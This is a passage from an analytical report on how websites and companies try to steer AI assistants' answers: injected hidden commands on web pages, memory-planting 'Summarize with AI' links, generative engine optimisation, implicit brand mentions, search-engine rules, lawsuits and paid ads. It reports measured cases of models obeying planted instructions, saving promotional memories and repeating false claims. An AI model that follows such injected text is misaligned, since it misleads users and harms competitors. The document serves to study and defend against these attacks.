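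The 541 copies make up more than a third of all the reputation cases and almost certainly all but one of the 542 forced citations. They probably result from a single decision by whoever runs the site. The survey therefore found two site owners who try to force citations, and the count of 542 mostly reflects the size of one website.

Other injections are similarly concentrated. Fifty-four templates, each a group of texts that differ only in a few words, account for 95% of the injections. One host had 2,180 injections. This repetition makes known texts easier to recognise, but a new text written for a single page would be harder to find.

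About 78% of the injections were in a site's own content, and 20% were in material that platforms host for other people. Only 1.4% came from user interactions, such as comments. Planted comments like those Zhang and colleagues simulated therefore seem uncommon in this archive, though it covers social platforms poorly.

### Age, growth and sophistication

Many of the injections are not new. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier versions of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites. Of the pages with an archived copy, the following shares already contained an injection.

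| Time before October 2025 | Share with an injection |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 65.8% |

The researchers interpret this as durability, but their sample included only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it left out pages whose owners had removed one earlier. The table shows that the injections in the sample were often old, but it does not show that two-thirds of all injections survive a year.

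In January 2026, the researchers reloaded the pages that had injections in the part of the code a browser can display. They could no longer find about 34% of those 4,608 injections. Some had been in job listings that had since closed or forms that had changed, though a site might also have shown the automated browser something different. Only 236 injections were visible to a human visitor.

Google repeated its scan on several monthly collections and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Its malicious category consists of data theft and destruction, such as attempts to delete a user's files. Google classes search optimisation separately, so the 32% rise doesn't show that planted recommendations have become more common. Google also published no counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

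Google judged the attempts it found to be unsophisticated. Most of the malicious examples seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and few used the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Google expects the number and quality of attempts to rise because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work. The forecast comes from a company that sells AI products and security services, but the reasoning is plausible.

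### Whether models follow the injections

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different injections at random from this collection and tried each on 13 models in four page formats, for a total of 5,200 summarising trials. They checked every answer by hand. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Models | Trials | Followed the injection | Identified it as an injection | Error |
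|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The first three groups are models that anyone can download, sorted by size. The closed models are OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, whose sizes aren't public. With plain text, small models followed 8% of the injections, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

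The format results are hard to interpret because an assistant can fail to follow an injection simply by crashing. A page's full code is much longer than its text, and some models could not fit it into their context windows.

| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
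| Page code with the server's technical information | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Without the failed trials, the rate for page code rises to only about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. This correction is incomplete because the small models failed most often and were also the easiest to manipulate. The snapshot is a better comparison because it caused few errors, and its rate was less than a third of that for plain text. The structure of a page therefore probably helps models recognise an injection, but less than the 0.2% figure suggests.

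In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction as an attack but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. A tester who counted warnings as successful defences would have misclassified these answers.

The task does not fully explain the low success rate, since hidden commands also succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when Chen and colleagues asked for recommendations. It may still matter, because the 100 injections were of all kinds, and a demand for random numbers is obviously out of place when a model is summarising a page. A request to recommend a water filter fits much better into a conversation about water filters.

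Injections that rarely succeed can still matter. Khodayari and colleagues point to job applications and customer support, where one manipulated answer could have serious consequences. They also note that most of the injections are fixed texts written for no particular model, and that versions adapted to specific systems might succeed more often.

### Links that add to an assistant's memory

A site owner can also try to influence an assistant without waiting for a search to return the page. Many websites now have a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prompt the site wrote. The prompt contains a request for a summary and sometimes an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source.

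In February 2026, Microsoft named this practice AI recommendation poisoning. Its security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant promotional memories. These came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance, law and food. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that puts the number of companies at over 50. That figure seems to be based on the number of prompts.

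All 31 companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. In most of the published examples, the company asked the assistant to treat it as an authority or a source for future citations, but the most aggressive tried to store a full sales pitch, including product features. Another company promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's.

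Microsoft traced the practice to free tools and website plugins whose makers advertise them as a way to get cited by AI assistants. This helps explain why such different businesses used similar prompts. A recipe site's owner may have installed a plugin for its convenient buttons and given little thought to what the buttons could add to an assistant's memory.

A link also changes who the instruction appears to come from. If Tarnwell puts its request on a web page, the assistant receives it in a search result, which has no authority under OpenAI's rules. The same request in a link arrives as a message from the user, whose instructions the assistant should normally follow. A model trained to ignore instructions in web pages could therefore still follow this one. To avoid that, it would have to detect that the user had clicked a link instead of writing the message.

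The companies in Microsoft's report used links, but Microsoft lists two other ways to plant a memory. Someone can put the instruction in a web page, document or e-mail that the assistant later reads, as Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023, or persuade users to paste in a prompt. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security firm Forcepoint has since described the web-page version, in which hidden text becomes a stored "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks. Forcepoint presented this as a threat model, which describes how an attack could work but doesn't establish how often it happens.

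### Why a saved preference outlasts the page

An instruction on a web page can affect an answer only if a search returns the page. The instruction may then stay in the model's input for the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation starts without it, and the assistant has to find the page again. The effect ends if the page's owner deletes the instruction or the page drops out of the search results.

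A memory entry is a separate copy that the assistant's provider stores with the user's account. The assistant can load it in later conversations, along with real preferences such as a liking for short answers, without visiting the page again. Even if Tarnwell took down its whole website, the assistant might still remember the company as a trusted source. The entry may also look like something the user chose, because a short note about Tarnwell might not record that the company wrote it.

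An attacker can plant a memory in an AI assistant long before it has any effect, which Giorgio Severi calls "temporal decoupling" in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026). A single planted memory can also affect the assistant many times.

An example with invented numbers shows why repetition matters. Suppose a user will ask 20 questions next year to which Tarnwell could be relevant. As before, searches return Tarnwell's page for 5% of such questions, and the instruction raises the recommendation rate by 35 percentage points when the assistant reads it. The page then produces an average of 20 × 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.35 extra recommendations. A saved memory with the same effect on every question would produce 20 × 0.35 = 7. Even if the assistant saved the memory only one time in ten, the average would be 0.7, twice that of the page. But the memory affects only users who click the link,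 while anyone's search might return the page.

Many of the prompts contain instructions to remember the company as a trusted source, not just to recommend it. This may be because people rarely ask about any one product, such as water filters. A company gains more if the assistant trusts it on household products generally, since that could also influence answers about vacuum cleaners and smoke alarms. Microsoft adds that many of the sites involved have comment sections or forums. An assistant that trusts a whole site might also trust strangers' comments there.

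The delay also makes the cause difficult to trace. Microsoft gives the example of a hypothetical finance chief who clicks a summary button on a blog and, weeks later, signs a large contract with the supplier that the assistant recommends. By then he or she has forgotten the button, and the sources listed in the answer don't show its influence. Most assistants let users view and delete their saved memories, but someone has to suspect a problem before looking.

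### The case for the buttons

In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, Casey Markee, a search consultant who advises food and lifestyle sites, says that hundreds of bloggers have begun experimenting with these buttons. Markee agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive but thinks most buttons just fill in a prompt that the user can read, edit or ignore. On this view, asking an assistant to remember a recipe site is like bookmarking it. The memory also belongs to one user, so it can't change search rankings or anyone else's answers.

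There is evidence that people use the buttons for their own purposes. On one large food blog, users clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 to scale a recipe and 1,531 for dietary changes, compared with 745 for a summary. Most of these users wanted help with cooking, and a ready-made prompt saved them some typing.

The bookmark comparison works if the button is labeled with what it does. A user who clicks "Remember this site" has made a choice about their own assistant, much like one who asks it to skip an outlet they dislike. But a user who clicks "Summarize with AI" has asked for a summary, and most people wouldn't expect that click to affect what the assistant recommends next month. They could have read the full prompt, but that doesn't mean they agreed to it. Markee nevertheless defends a prompt that asks the assistant to summarize the page and to associate the site with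 expertise in a subject. That prompt is very close to the ones Microsoft calls poisoning.

The two accounts also differ on how much control users have. Microsoft says the prompts run automatically after a click, while Search Engine Land describes a prompt that the user must send. Both could be right about different assistants. An attentive user can remove the extra request before sending the prompt, but if it runs automatically, the user can read it only in the link's address before clicking.

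A memory affects only one person, which is a good reason to worry less about the public as a whole but little comfort to that person. Competitors and journalists can see a biased search ranking and complain about it, but only the user can see a biased memory.

### Attempts, not changed recommendations

Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories but didn't measure whether they changed any recommendations. A link can do so only if a user clicks it, the assistant saves the memory, and using that memory in a later conversation changes the answer. The count doesn't show whether any of these steps happened, and Microsoft published no figure for how many people clicked.

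It does say that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases, Microsoft could not reproduce behaviour that people had previously reported in its own Copilot. An unknown number of the 50 prompts may therefore have done nothing on some assistants.

The count of companies is also incomplete, because Microsoft looked at links in e-mail and would have missed a button that appeared only on a website. The hundreds of bloggers that Search Engine Land mentions aren't a better estimate, because many of their buttons may contain only a request for a recipe conversion. Markee finds no evidence that the buttons lead to more citations in AI answers at scale. The food blog received 1,835 visits from ChatGPT between November 2025 and March 2026, up from 232 a year earlier, but it had also added written summaries to its pages. The figures don't show how much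 of the increase came from the buttons, the summaries or general growth in the use of ChatGPT.

A tester could measure the effect with the same kind of comparison that works for web pages, asking the same question in new conversations before and after deleting only the planted memory. They would also need to record how often the assistant saved the memory. No one appears to have published such a test on the prompts Microsoft found, or a later count of the companies using them.

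## Where search optimisation ends and manipulation begins

The makers of memory-link tools market them as a form of search engine optimisation (SEO), the ordinary practice of making web pages easier to find. Microsoft compares the links to adware because they keep promoting one brand to a user who never knowingly agreed to it. Websites have competed for places in search results for decades, and much of what they now do to appear in AI answers is just as harmless.

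### What optimisation changes

SEO changes the order of links. If Aldermere gives its product page a clearer title and other sites link to it, the page might move from 12th to fourth in searches for water filters. The user still sees each page listed under its owner's name and chooses which to open.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) changes how much of an AI-written answer draws on a page. Suppose an assistant writes 200 words about water filters, and 20 of them rely on Aldermere's page. Aldermere then adds a clear table of lead measurements, and 60 of the 200 words in the next answer rely on the page. Its share has risen from 10% to 30%, although its place in the search results may be the same.

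Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimisation (GEO) as a research subject in a 2024 paper. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani (2026) summarises GEO's aim as making content more visible, more often cited or better represented in generated answers.

Later evidence weakens the case for GEO services, since the ordinary edits that Puerto and colleagues tested mostly had little effect. In a guide announced in May 2026, Google tells site owners that its AI answers rely on its normal ranking systems, so SEO still matters. It also lists popular GEO techniques they can ignore, including special files for AI systems and rewriting pages just for machines.

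Microsoft is more receptive to GEO than Google is. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft's February 2026 guidelines for Bing define GEO as work on a page's eligibility to support AI answers, and that Microsoft warns it doesn't guarantee citations. Microsoft recommends covering one topic per page and putting the essential facts near the top. Google considers this unnecessary because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. Whether or not the advice is necessary, a site owner who follows it deceives nobody, because the assistant gets clearer information and still has to evaluate it.

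### Five questions

Five questions help to separate practices like these from manipulation:

1. Is the text addressed to people, or only to machines?
2. Can a visitor see it?
3. Is it true?
4. Does it argue for its author, or try to suppress others?
5. Can the user still compare the alternatives?

Criticising a competitor counts as argument if the writer gives reasons that the assistant can check. Suppression means getting a competitor or source excluded from the answer without giving such reasons.

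| Practice | For people? | Visible? | True? | Suppresses others? | Can the user compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear product data | Yes, with some parts for machines | Mostly | Anyone can check | No | Yes |
| A company's own "best of" list | Yes | Yes | The ranking is an opinion, but claims of testing may be false | It ranks competitors lower but names them | Yes, if the answer identifies the list's author |
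| Paid reviews | Yes | The review is visible, but the payment may not be | Depends on the reviewer | Sometimes | Yes, but one side has bought extra support |
| Hidden text | No | No | Possibly | Sometimes | Only without knowing what influenced the answer |
| An injected command | No | Usually not | A command is neither true nor false | Sometimes | Not if the assistant obeys |
| A memory link | No, its prompt is for the assistant | Only to someone who reads the full prompt | Its claim to be trustworthy is untested | It favours one source in later answers | Not easily, because the effect may come weeks later |

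The first two questions can't settle a case by themselves. Many shops, for example, include a machine-readable copy of a product's details in the page's code, where visitors don't see it. Google says this is still worth doing as part of ordinary SEO, and it is harmless as long as the copy matches what visitors see on the page. Conversely, Tarnwell's command to AI assistants would still be a command even if Tarnwell printed it in large type at the top of its page.

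Companies' own "best of" lists are harder to judge. Suppose Tarnwell publishes a list of the ten best water filters and puts its own filter first. A visitor can see that Tarnwell wrote the list, and it may contain useful facts about the other nine filters. The list becomes misleading if Tarnwell pretends to have tested them, or if an assistant repeats the ranking without saying that it is Tarnwell's.

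Google's AI answers often use such lists without accepting the ranking. The search consultant Lily Ray examined 100 queries about business software, looking at brands that had ranked themselves first on their own pages. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of the answers that cited those pages left the brand out of the recommendation. A company's own list can therefore help to sell a competitor's product. But the figure has no comparison group of similar brands that published no list, so it doesn't show whether the lists helped or hurt. Rijo also notes that Ray has a commercial stake, since such consultancies sell audits and recovery work for penalised sites.

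Google's John Mueller discouraged the tactic on practical grounds in an interview, arguing that Google's systems will eventually catch up with low-effort ways of appearing in AI answers. Schwartz (2026) described the interview in October in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*.

With paid reviews, the main difficulty is the third question. A reviewer paid by Tarnwell may have tested the filter properly and written an honest account. But if Tarnwell pays three reviewers and none discloses it, an assistant may treat their praise as three independent opinions. Even if each review is accurate, the set could still be misleading, because Tarnwell paid only people who liked the filter.

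### A difference in kind or in degree

Many people in the search business see injected commands as an old trick, similar to the keywords that website owners hid on their pages decades ago to improve their rankings. Search Engine Journal accepts the resemblance but points out that hidden keywords affect where a search engine ranks a page, while hidden instructions affect what a language model concludes.

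On this view, injection differs in kind from SEO because it replaces the assistant's judgement and presents the result as the assistant's own. If SEO brings Tarnwell's page to the top of the results, visitors can still see that a manufacturer is praising its own filter and allow for that, whereas a successful injected command makes the praise come from an assistant they expect to be impartial. Microsoft argues that people may accept an assistant's confident statement without the scrutiny they would give it on an unfamiliar website. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion by the assistant swayed far more people than a place at the top of its list, which supports the idea that it matters whether a recommendation appears to come from the assistant.

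Hidden commands override an assistant's judgement much more often in some situations than in others. Search Engine Journal describes a July 2026 study by Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin, who put hidden instructions in 100 academic papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review them. Instructions that asked for a favourable review succeeded more than 98% of the time. In the SearchGEO experiment, hidden commands succeeded in 0.3% of cases. The two studies used different models and instructions, so the gap has no single explanation. One likely factor is that an assistant reviewing a paper receives one document, which its user has asked it to work through, while a search assistant receives many and can rely on the others.

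The opposing view is that injection differs from SEO only in degree, because low-ranked links are also rarely seen. Suppose that one searcher in 1,000 looks as far as the 40th result. A competitor who pushes *Household Bench* down to 40th place hides it from 999 of every 1,000 searchers, and an assistant that omits the magazine hides it from all of them. The difference would hardly affect the magazine's sales. Users have also always had to trust a search engine's judgement, since few know how it ranks pages.

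Job applications show how the two techniques can merge. According to Search Engine Journal, Mohan Zhang and co-authors examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them. More than 90% of those injections were blocks of hidden keywords with no explicit instruction, much like those website owners once wrote for search engines. The software reading them may now be a language model that evaluates the candidate.

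The argument from low-ranked links works well for omission but is less convincing for endorsement and disparagement, because a list of links contains no claims of its own. A manipulated ranking could have buried *The New York Times*, but it could not have added a claim that the newspaper had lost its credibility, as Bing Chat did in 2023. Even with omission, the one searcher in 1,000 matters, because that person could be the magazine's editor, who would never see a stranger's conversation with an assistant.

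### One brand name in an ordinary article

A November 2026 experiment by Kriplani and Haohan Wang is a hard case for both views. They took 1,000 informational articles on subjects such as health, travel and home improvement, and used software to add one passing mention of an invented brand to each. The mention contained no instruction, recommendation or claim that the product was better than others. They then asked five language models questions that did not name the brand, and gave the models the ten passages a search system ranked as most relevant.

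The table shows the results for brands that matched the article's subject. Some questions were close to the article's content, while others were about its general subject. GPT-5-mini had the highest rates of the five models, and Llama 3.1 8B generally had the lowest.

| Result | Question close to the article | General question |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned the passage with the brand | 82.2% | 48.0% |
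| GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand | 62.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5-mini recommended it | 45.3% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the brand | 45.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B recommended it | 29.2% | 13.7% |

When GPT-5-mini received the passage for one of the closer questions, it mentioned the brand 75.9% of the time. Multiplying that by the 82.2% chance of retrieval gives about 62%, which agrees with the overall rate in the table. GPT-5-mini recommended brands from an unrelated field somewhat less often, but still did so in 33.5% of answers to the closer questions and 17.5% of answers to the general ones.

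No article recommended the brand, so every recommendation in the table came from the models. The newer GPT-5-mini was more susceptible than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which suggests that greater ability alone doesn't prevent the problem.

Real search results would probably produce lower rates. The researchers left out product comparisons, product lists and articles that already mentioned many brands, so the search results contained few other products for a model to recommend. A real search for water filters would return many. The search covered 1,000 articles instead of the web, and the altered article was always among them. The figures also come from the most effective of three ways of adding the mention. With the simplest, GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand in 44.2% of answers to the closer questions. A language model classified which answers were recommendations, and Kriplani and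 Wang acknowledge that it may have made mistakes.

Human readers would often miss the mention too. Eight people each judged 25 of these altered paragraphs and considered the text promotional 31% of the time. The test was small, and readers who weren't looking for promotion might notice it even less often.

The answers to all five questions are reassuring here. People can read the sentence, it need not be false, it doesn't suppress anyone, and the user can still compare products. Yet if Tarnwell paid for a passing mention in an article about lead pipes to appear in AI answers, most readers would want to know. An editor who owns a Tarnwell filter could have written the same sentence in good faith. Asking whether the writer has disclosed an interest would separate these cases, but neither an assistant nor a reader can answer that sixth question from the article alone.

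The experiment also weakens the claim that injection differs from optimisation because it makes the assistant recommend a product in its own voice. The assistant recommended the brand that way without receiving any command. A command is still distinctive because the assistant can refuse it without assessing the product.

### The search engines' rules

Microsoft was early to prohibit prompt injection by name. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) quotes a rule against web content that attempts prompt injection on language models used by Bing. Bing could demote or remove sites that broke the rule.

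In the February 2026 rewrite, Microsoft expanded this short rule into a section called "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation", which covers attempts to interfere with the models behind Bing or Copilot. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft also widened its rule against keyword stuffing to include language engineered to trigger citations or AI responses. A page can therefore break Bing's rules without containing a command.

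Google's policy is more general. Search Engine Roundtable reported on 15 May 2026 that Google had extended the opening paragraph of its spam policies to cover AI answers. Google now defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems into featuring content prominently, and gives attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search as an example. It detects violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. Sites that violate the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

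Several of Google's more specific rules correspond to rows in the table of practices:

- **Hidden text:** Google prohibits content that a site places on a page "solely to manipulate search engines" and that visitors can't easily see. Text for screen readers is allowed, as are menus and panels that open when a visitor clicks.
- **Different versions for people and machines:** A site may not show search engines one thing and visitors another in order to mislead them and improve its ranking.
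- **Paid links:** Companies may buy links for advertising, but must label them in the page's code so that they don't improve a site's ranking. Sending someone a free product in return for a review with a link also counts as a purchase.
- **False information:** Google's rule on scams covers sites that intentionally display false information about a business or service.

Google's policies don't mention prompt injection or companies' own "best of" lists. Their general definition of spam probably covers a planted command, visible or not, because its purpose is to manipulate an AI response. It is less clear whether the definition covers "best of" lists, which many companies write partly to influence rankings and partly because customers read them. Google reserves the right to act against spam that its policies don't describe, so it could penalise the worst lists without banning all of them.

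Much of this depends on the writer's purpose, which makes the rules hard to enforce against the brand mentions in Kriplani and Wang's experiment. Google tells companies in its guide that seeking "inauthentic" mentions is less helpful than it seems, because its systems favour good content and block spam. The experiment's mentions were in otherwise good content, so Google would need other evidence, such as a record of payment or mentions of the same brand in many unrelated articles.

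Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on how hard it is to police manipulation at its source. If Tarnwell adds a promotional comment to a popular forum thread, Google can demote the page, but that mainly punishes the forum and the people who wrote the honest comments. Tarnwell's own website may not violate any rules.

These rules only partly cover memory links. Google's policies govern what appears in Google Search, while a memory link sends a prompt directly to the user's assistant, which may belong to another company. Microsoft's section on AI manipulation could apply to a site whose links target Copilot. Bing could perhaps also penalise a site whose links open a different assistant, but Microsoft's rule, as reported, concerns its own products.

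### False advertising, disparagement and defamation

Demoting Tarnwell's page would not compensate *Household Bench* for a damaged reputation, so the magazine or a competitor might go to court. In the United States, section 43(a)(1)(B) of the Lanham Act, a federal trademark and advertising law, lets businesses sue over false advertising. According to the law firm Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a court can stop a campaign before the final judgment. If a claim is literally false, the competitor can also rely on a presumption that it deceived consumers instead of conducting a survey. Troutman discusses companies that exaggerate their own use of AI, but section 43(a)(1)(B) also covers false claims about someone else's goods.

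A claim of product disparagement concerns false statements that damage the sale of goods, and it usually requires proof of a specific financial loss. Defamation law protects the reputation of a person or organisation. If Tarnwell's hidden text falsely states that Aldermere's filter leaks lead, Aldermere might sue for false advertising or disparagement. If it falsely states that *Household Bench* takes bribes, the magazine would more naturally sue for defamation.

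All three laws depend on a false or misleading statement, so they fit the four forms of source blocking unevenly. A bare request to leave out the magazine contains no claim that a court could find false. A vague caveat may pass as an opinion. Tarnwell's boast that it is the only reliable source may count as puffery, exaggerated praise that US courts don't expect customers to take literally. The accusation of bribery is the easiest to challenge in court. This argument rests on general principles, and judges could take a different view of a hidden command.

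A federal court in Illinois has considered a related case about an alleged attack on a competitor's search ranking. Montway, which arranges car transport, accuses its rival Nexus of placing links to Montway's site on disreputable websites to make Google treat the site as untrustworthy. The clickable text of some links allegedly referred to gambling or illegal drugs. Fernandez (2026), in *US Judge Lets Toxic Backlink Sabotage Claim Proceed as False Advertising*, puts the alleged number of links at more than 2,350.

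On 2 June 2026, Judge Matthew Kennelly allowed the federal claims for false advertising and trademark infringement to proceed but dismissed a claim under California law. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a case, so Kennelly has not found that Nexus placed the links or owes Montway anything.

The reasoning could still help the target of a planted attack. Kennelly treated the links as an innovation in communications media and compared them to negative advertising, because both denigrate a competitor. A lawyer for Aldermere could make the same argument about hidden text that tells assistants Aldermere's filter leaks lead.

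The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet finds this part of the decision unpersuasive. In Tushnet (2026), *court allows TM and false advertising claims against "toxic backlink" SEO disparagement*, she objects that the alleged harm is "purely algorithmic", because the theory works even if no customer looks at the links. She also points out that Montway's spending on advertising doesn't make Nexus's links advertising. An attack through an assistant might partly avoid the first objection, because the customer never sees Tarnwell's hidden text but does read the false claim if the assistant repeats it. If the assistant merely stops recommending Aldermere, the objection applies in full.

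It also matters who is speaking. Advertising Law Updates' *A Customer's Social Media Posts Complaining About the Brand are not "Advertising"* describes a Wisconsin case in which a flooring company complained on social media about a product it had used, and the manufacturer sued for false advertising. The court refused to order the posts taken down while the case continued. An annoyed customer who attacks Tarnwell in a forum is therefore in a different position from a competitor who pays for the same comment.

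In a pending Texas case about that kind of payment, the maker of Meowant litter boxes has accused a competitor of paying TikTok accounts for fake, disparaging reviews (Berg, 2026, *Litter Box Maker Starts False Ads Catfight With TikTokers*). The complaint includes claims of false advertising and defamation, among others, according to PPC Land's *Cat litter box maker sues competitor over alleged TikTok influencer deception*. The allegations concern videos for human viewers, but an assistant might also retrieve such reviews.

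Courts have punished people for hiding instructions to AI systems in court filings. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that in August 2026 a Connecticut judge sanctioned a man who had done this in his own lawsuit, taking away his right to file electronically. The judge held that the attempt was improper even though it failed, and compared it to having an automated agent communicate secretly with a juror. JetStream, a security company, describes an earlier case in which a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers for the same practice. Both courts were protecting their own proceedings, where each side is entitled to see what the other tells the judge. The rulings can't simply be carried over to product pages, because a manufacturer owes its competitors no similar duty of disclosure on its own website.

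### When the assistant repeats the accusation

The magazine could also sue the company that runs the assistant, which is much easier to identify than the author of a planted sentence. In the United States, such cases have mostly gone badly for plaintiffs. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over an undisputedly false ChatGPT statement. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains that the user knew ChatGPT might make things up, which counted against treating the statement as a factual claim. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in other early cases have also struggled, often because of disclaimers or a lack of proven harm.

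A Munich court took a very different position on 28 May 2026, when it held Google directly liable for its AI Overview, the generated answer above its search results. The overview had falsely linked publishers to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect participant, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable because the overview had combined its sources into new statements that none of the cited pages contained. It also rejected the argument that users should have checked the answer themselves. The court granted an interim injunction, and Newswav's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* notes that Google could appeal.

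The court's reasoning fits the view that a written answer is a different kind of thing from a list of links. That reasoning may apply less clearly to a planted accusation, since an assistant that copies a false claim from Tarnwell's page has not invented it. Google could argue that it only passed on what a third party wrote, to which *Household Bench* could reply that the assistant presented the accusation as its own conclusion.

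Vetrugno sees the Munich decision as part of a pattern. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted, on different legal grounds, that a company can be responsible for its AI system's output. The Hamm decision, which rests on unfair-competition law, can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A ruling there would carry much more weight than the regional decisions and might determine whether a German publisher even needs to find the person who planted an accusation.

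## Advertising sold by the assistant's own provider

Tarnwell could also reach people who ask about water filters by paying the company that runs the assistant. That company would then know about the promotion, earn money from it and decide where it appears. It could keep the advertisement separate from the answer, as newspapers and search engines have long done. But if it lets payment influence the answer, it may mislead users as badly as a planted sentence would. The instruction would then come from the company itself, as it did when Grok was told to ignore certain sources.

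### Which assistants carry advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August it had tens of thousands of advertisers and offered ads in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not in accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* also says that people on the Free plan can switch the ads off in return for fewer messages and features.

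Google places ads around its AI Overviews in more than 200 markets. According to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, ads can also appear inside an overview, but only in English and in 12 countries. Advertisers can't request or refuse placement inside an overview. In *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), Google announced that it is testing more ad formats in AI Mode, its conversational version of search. One of them, Highlighted Answers, puts an ad in AI Mode's list of recommendations.

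Anthropic sells no advertising in Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers and product placements that users did not ask for.

| Product | Where ads appear | Label | Promise about answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below an answer, or on screen while ChatGPT generates an image | "Sponsored" | Ads do not influence answers |
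| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or within the overview | "Sponsored results" above or below it | None on Google's help page |
| Google AI Mode (tests) | Among the recommendations, or as a reply to the question | "Sponsored" | Gemini's explanation of the product is "independent" |
| Claude | Nowhere | None needed | No advertiser influence |

The Keyword, a marketing site, reports that Microsoft has been testing ad formats inside Copilot conversations in Bing since late 2025. Perplexity tested ads in 2024 and 2025 but dropped them in February 2026 to protect users' trust, according to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, an anonymous web page that is weak evidence by itself. Google's Gemini app may be next to carry ads, since *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind job listing for work on ads based on users' conversations.

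OpenAI uses information from ChatGPT conversations to select ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that the company uses a custom language model to work out what the user wants over several turns and to run an auction among advertisers, which takes into account each ad's relevance and the advertiser's bid. If the user has allowed personalised ads, the system can also draw on past chats and saved memories. OpenAI promises that no information passes from the ads to the conversation. The ads run on separate systems from the chat model, which by default has no access to them. So if Tarnwell wins the auction, its ad could appear directly below an answer that recommends Aldermere.

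Google makes a narrower promise about AI Mode, where Gemini writes an explanation of the advertised product that appears next to the advertiser's own material. Google calls this explanation independent. The advertiser may not control the wording, but the explanation appears only because the advertiser paid. For a related shopping format, Google tells retailers that Gemini will explain why their product "may be the right choice", whereas an independent reviewer could also conclude that it was the wrong one.

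### Beside the answer, inside it, or planted

Suppose a user asks an assistant about water filters and sees Tarnwell's name. Tarnwell may have bought a labelled advertisement below the answer, paid the provider to have the assistant mention its filter in the answer, or planted a sentence on a web page without paying the provider. A recommendation that someone has paid for or planted is a sponsored recommendation, whether or not the user knows.

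| | Labelled ad beside the answer | Paid mention inside the answer | Planted mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Tarnwell pays the provider | Tarnwell pays the provider | Tarnwell may pay someone to plant it, but not the provider |
| Who knows? | Tarnwell, the provider and any user who notices the label | Tarnwell and the provider, and the user only if there is a label | Usually only Tarnwell and anyone it hired |
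| Who can remove it? | The provider, and the user can hide it | The provider | The page's owner, or the provider if it finds the sentence |
| Who answers for it? | Tarnwell for the claims, the provider for the label | Both, since the provider's model wrote the sentence | Tarnwell, if anyone can trace it, and possibly the provider |

A provider can stop a paid mention whenever it wants, because it has a contract and a record of the payment, but it has to discover a planted mention before it can stop it. The 2023 demonstration of an undisclosed advertisement on Bing Chat belongs in the last column, even though a secret paid mention would have looked much the same to the user.

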